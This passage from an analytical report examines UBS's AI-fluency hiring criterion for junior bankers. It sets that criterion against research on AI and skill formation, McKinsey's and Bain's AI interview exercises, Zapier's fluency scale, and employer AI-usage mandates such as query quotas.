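The school trial is further from banking, since the pupils were teenagers learning a fixed syllabus. Its comparison of two tools built on the same model is the most useful part for banks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports the same pattern across other controlled experiments, in which AI can improve people's immediate work while their ability without it stays flat or falls, and the result varies a lot with how the tool works. The paper also stresses that there is no proof that AI is eroding learning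 on a large scale.

### Ways to protect learning

A bank could set up its software to give trainees hints. Anthropic says AI companies already offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, that are meant to build understanding. Anthropic sells such a product, so it benefits if people believe the right settings solve the problem, but the school trial is independent evidence for hints. Hints suit a training exercise better than a live deal, where the team needs the finished spreadsheet.

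Another approach is to have trainees do the work without AI first. The Nature Medicine article recommends three stages for doctors: becoming competent without AI, learning how far to trust it, and then using it under supervision. At a bank, graduates might build their first few merger models by hand, then look for planted errors in AI-built models, and only then use AI on client work. This order makes sense, but it is based on theories of learning rather than a trial comparing it with alternatives.

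AI-free practice could also be hard to enforce. In a pilot of the programming experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25 per cent still did. They were anonymous online workers, and a graduate who might lose a job would probably be more careful. Even so, a bank that wants its graduates to practise without AI should supervise them or turn the tools off.

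Supervision can also help when trainees do use AI. A senior banker could ask a junior to explain why the model added the debt, or to predict how the result will change if profit falls by a tenth. This makes the junior do something like what the high-scoring programmers chose to do. Those who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who left everything to AI, and scored 26 percentage points higher. If anything similar holds in banking, protecting learning would use only a small part of the time that AI saves. It would also take up the senior banker's time, which a busy bank may find harder to accept.

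Tests without AI can show whether any of this has worked. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025. The site did not enforce any limit on AI. Yao looked at which users reached two international competitions where AI is banned and contestants are supervised in person. The patterns suggested that people who used AI to add to their practice qualified, while those who used it to avoid practising did not. Yao did not assign anyone to either habit, so other differences between the users could explain part of this result.

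UBS's ban on AI in its online tests works in a similar way at the hiring stage, but those tests measure general reasoning. To protect basic banking skills, UBS would need to test employees on banking after the training.

### Results at UBS

UBS has published no results for the AI Fluency Pathway. The closest evidence is feedback from its AI Expert Symposium, a series of events for 3,800 staff in 2026. In New York, 80 per cent of those who answered a survey said they had become more proficient in AI topics. These are self-ratings, which barely correlate with tested skill, and UBS doesn't say how many people answered.

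TNW is encouraged that the Pathway covers responsible use rather than speed. But a graduate can learn every rule about confidential data and still not know that a valuation should account for debt. In the Zurich programme, Wealth Management Essentials+, which UBS describes as building knowledge of the business, is more likely to teach this. A graduate's basic skills may depend more on that course, and on how managers correct everyday work, than on the AI training.

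TNW also says that nobody will know whether UBS's approach has worked until the class of 2027 is running deals, about ten years from now. It may take that long to assess the graduates' judgement fully, but UBS could learn a lot much sooner. It could ask new graduates to find ten planted errors in a financial model without AI, then repeat the exercise with a different model at the end of the programme. It could also compare teams that use AI heavily with teams that don't, which would be more informative if UBS chose at random which graduates did their early exercises by hand. The Zurich graduates start in February 2027 and finish in the summer of 2028, so the bank could have its first answers within two years.

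## How other employers ask for AI skills

UBS asks applicants to describe how they have used AI, but some other employers check the skill more directly. The consulting firm McKinsey watches candidates work with a chatbot, and the software company Zapier grades them on a published scale. Others count how often their existing staff use AI, which is the weakest method because people can raise the count without doing anything useful. Among banks, Santander has the closest known parallel to UBS's AI criterion.

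### A line in the advert

Santander has sought "advanced AI users" for certain graduate programmes in its corporate and investment bank, according to company filings cited by FStech. Applicants would presumably have to support this with examples, as at UBS. The word "advanced" sets a level of skill, which UBS's AI criterion does not. This is useful when almost every student uses AI, because it might put off applicants who have only asked a chatbot to summarise an article.

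However, FStech doesn't define "advanced", so students have to rate themselves, and self-ratings barely match tested skill. An overconfident student would apply, but a modest one might not. UBS avoids this by asking for an example.

Santander does not seem to ask for AI skills in every description of its graduate jobs. On its international graduate programme page, Santander CIB, the corporate and investment bank, describes the people it wants as interested in finance, analytical, committed and good at teamwork and communication, but does not list AI skills. UBS's general careers pages also leave them out, so the omission doesn't mean FStech was wrong.

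The Financial Times judged UBS to be among the first big financial institutions to ask junior bankers for AI skills explicitly. That claim is plausible but will remain unproven until somebody compares complete, dated adverts from several banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America. Goldman Sachs' 2027 advert for summer analysts in London equity research doesn't mention AI, while UBS's advert for interns in the same field and city does. But Goldman's advert lists no skills or grades at all, so the omission of AI means very little.

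### How many adverts mention AI

By late June 2026, 9.4 per cent of British job adverts mentioned AI or related tools, up from about 2 per cent in 2023. The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges* reports these figures from the job site Indeed. In banking and finance the share was 16.9 per cent. The earliest known UBS advert with the AI criterion appeared a month later, so UBS was not the first financial employer to mention AI. But many of the other adverts were probably for specialists or experienced staff, so the newspaper's narrower claim about junior bankers could still be true.

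Mentioning AI in an advert is also much less than requiring AI skills. UBS's 2025 advert for London interns would presumably count as a mention, although it referred only to the bank's own use of AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that roughly a quarter of adverts mentioning AI gave little context for how the job would involve it. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) gives "we are an AI-first company" as a typical phrase. Cory Stahle, an economist at the Hiring Lab, told Axios that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI".

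The accounting and consulting firm PwC uses a narrower measure, counting only adverts for jobs that require AI skills. Its data come from Lightcast, a company that collects job adverts. The financial services edition of PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that these made up 5.4 per cent of the sector's adverts worldwide in 2025, up from 3.4 per cent a year earlier. The British edition reports only 2.2 per cent across all sectors.

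| Jobs | Period | What counts | Share of adverts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs, Britain | Late June 2026 | Any mention of AI or AI tools | 9.4% | Indeed |
| Banking and finance, Britain | Late June 2026 | Any mention of AI or AI tools | 16.9% | Indeed |
| All jobs, United States | January 2026 | Any reference to AI | About 4% | Axios |
| All jobs, Britain | 2025 | AI skills required | 2.2% | PwC, from Lightcast data |
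| Financial services, worldwide | 2025 | AI jobs | 5.4% | PwC, from Lightcast data |

The two figures for all British jobs differ by a factor of four, partly because Indeed's is more recent but probably mostly because the two sources count different things. PwC's method comes closer to measuring what employers demand. PwC also found that 88 per cent of AI jobs in financial services were for people who use AI and only 12 per cent for people who build it, so UBS is not unusual in wanting people who use AI.

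Weak hiring in Britain cannot explain most of the increase in the share of adverts that mention AI skills. The share rises when other adverts disappear, but even if the total number of adverts had halved since 2023, a share of 2 per cent would only have become 4 per cent. The pattern is the same in Australia, where adverts that referred to AI skills rose 72.6 per cent in the year to October 2026 while all adverts fell 6.4 per cent, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*.

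The weak market may still have encouraged employers to ask more of applicants. Cyprus Mail's *AI skills demand hits record high despite broader UK hiring slump* (2026) reported that British adverts for graduate jobs were at their lowest since 2020 in the first half of 2026. An employer with far more applicants than places can add a criterion without worrying that too few will meet it.

### Why higher advertised pay proves little

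PwC reports that AI jobs in financial services offered 53 per cent more pay in 2025 than other jobs in the sector. The premium was 50 per cent for people who use AI and 78 per cent for people who build it. PwC splits a sector's adverts into AI jobs and all others and compares their pay, so its method cannot show that learning to use AI raises a banker's pay by half.

In a made-up case, a bank pays 90,000 for every senior job and 40,000 for every junior job, whether or not the advert mentions AI. It publishes 100 adverts:

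- Ten ask for AI skills. Seven of them are for senior jobs and three for junior ones, so the average pay is 75,000.
- The other 90 don't. Eighteen of them are for senior jobs and 72 for junior ones, so the average is 50,000.

The AI jobs at this bank pay 50 per cent more on average, but only because a larger share of them are senior. Nobody there would earn more by learning to use AI. AI jobs could also pay more on average if employers ask for AI skills more often in expensive cities, or together with other scarce skills such as programming.

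Advertised pay is incomplete too. Indeed Hiring Lab found that only about 58 per cent of British adverts give a salary, and a bank's advert usually leaves out the bonus, which can be a large part of a banker's income.

The British wage premium for AI skills rose from 11 per cent in 2024 to 34.2 per cent, according to PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026). Only the premium tripled, although PwC described wages for workers with AI skills as tripling. If other jobs pay 100, pay for AI jobs rose from 111 to about 134, or 21 per cent. That is still a large rise for one year, and it more likely reflects a change in which jobs ask for AI skills than a sudden jump in the value of those skills.

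A fairer test would compare pay for the same job, employer and city, with and without the AI requirement. The difference is probably zero for UBS's interns, since banks usually pay everyone in an intern class the same.

### A task with AI during the interview

McKinsey's interviewers can watch candidates use AI. In the firm's original pilot, business school graduates worked on a case study, a simplified client problem, using Lilli, its internal AI assistant. The Irish Times' *McKinsey challenges graduates to use AI chatbot in recruitment overhaul* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the exercise, who said it tested how candidates instructed Lilli and whether they had the "curiosity and judgment" to challenge its answers.

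The exercise has changed a good deal since then. Management Consulted's *McKinsey Lilli Interview* (2026), a guide from a company that coaches applicants, dates the first reports of the pilot to December 2025, when the result did not affect hiring. By July 2026 it counted as much as any other McKinsey interview, and candidates used the free version of ChatGPT. Only some offices use it, mostly in Europe. A typical interview has four steps:

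1. The candidate breaks down the client's problem and interprets data without AI.
2. The interviewer introduces the chatbot, and the candidate decides what to ask it.
3. The candidate decides which parts of the answer to keep, question or throw away.
4. The candidate finishes the case without AI.

Simone Jacobi, McKinsey's director of talent assessment, told Management Consulted that the firm cares less about how much candidates use AI than about "how well you question what it gives you". She said McKinsey could teach prompt writing on the job. UBS, by contrast, has not said which parts of AI fluency it selects for and which it teaches.

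McKinsey's method has an advantage over UBS's because the interviewer can watch whether a candidate notices an error, whereas a UBS candidate could make up a story about having caught one.

McKinsey also combines such a task with strict rules on cheating. Its general rules for assessments require candidates to work alone and use only pen and paper for notes and calculations, but it makes an exception for AI while an interviewer is watching. UBS could do the same and keep its ban on AI in the online tests. This would take little extra staff time if UBS followed McKinsey and replaced an existing interview with the task.

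The exercise is a flawed way to compare candidates, because a chatbot may answer them differently. One might get an answer with an obvious mistake to correct, and another a nearly perfect one. Interviewers could solve this by giving every candidate the same AI-made spreadsheet with three errors. They would no longer see how candidates write prompts, but McKinsey thinks it can teach that.

AI fluency is also hard to separate from general ability. A candidate who spots a wrong total may just be good at arithmetic. The distinction matters little if the employer wants that skill either way, but it means the interview may mostly repeat what McKinsey's other case interviews already measure. Nobody yet knows how well the scores predict job performance, because people hired through the scored version have worked for at most a few months.

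Applicants who can pay for coaching may have an advantage here too. Coaches for consulting interviews charge $200 to $500 an hour, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey built a free AI tool*. McKinsey's free tool lets applicants practise the quantitative parts of the interview as often as they like, which should reduce that advantage a little.

Since the autumn of 2026, candidates at Bain, another consulting firm, have described a longer exercise. Management Consulted reports that they get 40 minutes alone with a client's files, ChatGPT, Excel and PowerPoint, then present their answer for 10 minutes and defend it for 30. This is much closer to a junior banker's work than talking about AI. The interviewer does not see how the candidate used the chatbot, but should be able to tell from half an hour of questions whether the candidate understands the result.

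### A published scale

Since May 2025, Zapier, whose software automates tasks between other companies' apps, has required every new hire to meet a minimum standard of AI fluency. It grades candidates as Unacceptable, Capable, Adoptive or Transformative, and they need at least Capable. Under the first version of the standard, candidates were Capable if they had used at least one AI tool with a purpose, at work or privately.

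Zapier raised its minimum for AI skills within a year. *One year later* (St.Dic, 2026) explains that Capable now means AI is part of a person's core work, in "repeatable systems, not one-off prompts", with a clear effect on quality or efficiency. Zapier checks for this in the application, a first screening by a person or an AI, a skills test and an interview with an executive.

Zapier gives examples for each kind of job, and the work of its team that evaluates companies to buy is close to investment banking. Zapier rates people on that team "Unacceptable" if they use AI only for basic research, such as summarising a company. To be rated "Capable", they must use AI every week to compare similar companies, digest the seller's documents and draft the deal memo. They must also have a repeatable process that has improved over several deals, and be able to explain where they still make the decision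 themselves.

Zapier's main advantage over UBS is that it publishes its scale, so applicants can see in advance what a good answer looks like. Zapier also offers applicants training materials, and its interviewers have a shared standard.

However, the new minimum would be a poor fit for UBS's applicants. The hypothetical student who used AI to value a packaging company would easily have been rated Capable in 2025, but might be rated Unacceptable in 2026 because one valuation for a student society is not a repeatable system. Most undergraduates have never had a job with enough recurring work to build such a system.

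Zapier's scale for evaluating deals first lists built-in checks of AI output under Adoptive, one grade above the minimum, but a bank would have to make checking part of the minimum.

*The Problem With "AI Fluency"* makes the related argument that real AI literacy includes knowing when not to use AI, and that scales like Zapier's promote the opposite. This was a fair criticism of the first version of Zapier's scale, which listed being "skeptical of value" as Unacceptable. The second version is more careful. In its examples for human resources, Zapier objects to scepticism that is "untested, not informed", so a candidate who tried AI on a task and found it unreliable should not be penalised.

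Zapier reports that all its staff now use AI, but that doesn't show how skilled they are. The company also sells AI automation, so it has a commercial reason to present heavy use as a success. A more informative measure would be whether recruits graded Adoptive in 2025 did better work a year later than those graded Capable.

### Rules for existing staff

Some employers require AI skills of their existing staff. In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping software company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify" (Fortune, 2025). Teams that want more people must first show why AI cannot do the work. Developers must use AI when they build prototypes, according to The Logic's *Shopify staff must use AI, Lütke says*. In performance reviews, Lütke planned to ask staff and their colleagues about AI use (memo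 quoted in Willison, 2025).

Colleagues' opinions are better evidence than an interview answer in that they draw on months of real work, including spreadsheets that someone else had to fix. But a colleague may rate enthusiasm rather than skill, and Shopify's rule on hiring gives managers a reason to overstate or understate what AI can do, depending on whether they want more staff.

In February 2026 Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 employees, began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools, for use in that summer's decisions on promotion to leadership posts. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) reports that staff in 12 European countries are exempt. Two people called some of the tools "broken slop generators". It is unclear how much the log-ins counted in the promotion decisions. The accounting firm KPMG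 and Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, also link AI use to careers or pay, according to Fortune (2026).

Log-ins are easy to count and impossible to invent in an interview, but they don't measure the quality of the work. An employee who opens the tool every Monday without using it looks the same in the log-in records as one who uses it to improve a client's forecast.

The best evidence on what such targets do comes from a Chinese medical device company. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's rule that about 5,000 employees must each send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Employees who repeatedly missed the target faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. Only 14.8 per cent of employees had used the assistant before the rule, and another 40 per cent tried it in the first two months after the rule took effect.

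Much of the extra use was worthless. The researchers, who could read every query, found that 31 per cent were exact repeats or unrelated to work. Twelve per cent of users sent exactly 200 queries, and activity surged towards the end of each month.

After three months the company cut the target to 100, but its branches made the change at different times, and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per person per month, but about 26 of those were repeats or off-task, so useful queries hardly changed. Among more than 500 sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7 per cent.

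The increase in sales is surprisingly large, since dropping the 26 pointless queries would save less than an hour a month if each took two minutes. Sales staff may have saved more time than the average employee, or pressure to meet the target may have harmed their work in other ways. The branches were also not chosen at random, although their sales had followed similar trends before the change. The finding about pointless queries is more reliable because it is based on what people typed.

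A bank that wants reluctant staff to try AI could set a modest target for a few months, but it should not promote people for exceeding it. The cybersecurity company Mimecast is at least trying to avoid rewarding the wrong thing. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved.

Nearly a quarter of financial firms tie raises, bonuses or promotions to AI proficiency, and 42 per cent have formal criteria for judging it, according to a survey by the recruitment firm Selby Jennings. Reuters reported the survey in October 2026, in a story KSL carried as *Wall Street firms tie bonuses, promotions to AI skills, survey finds*. Selby Jennings' Dylan Gomez told Reuters there was still no established formula for how much pay depends on AI. *A quarter of financial firms tie pay and promotions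 to AI proficiency* (Angelo, 2026) adds that the practice is more common at smaller firms and financial technology companies, so it is probably rarer at banks the size of UBS.

The survey results warrant some caution because Reuters described the respondents as 500 executives, while Angelo described them as 500 companies. If several executives came from the same company, the results do not show what share of firms have such rules. A recruitment firm also benefits when employers and candidates worry about a new skill.

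### How UBS differs

UBS asks for AI skills in junior jobs, most of which don't involve building AI, and lets applicants choose how to show them. It uses the same sentence to ask for them from a trading intern and a graduate in internal audit, while Zapier writes separate examples for each kind of work.

This makes the AI criterion unusually open. A history student who used a model to transcribe 200 old letters, checked a sample against the originals and found that the model misread dates could offer that work as evidence. The same student would probably fall below Zapier's current minimum, and wouldn't know whether Santander would consider the work advanced. McKinsey would watch the student work instead of relying on the student's account.

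The open requirement suits a bank that accepts applicants without a finance degree, and it won't become outdated when the tools change. But it leaves the interviewer to decide whether 200 letters are worth as much as a finance student's valuation of a company.
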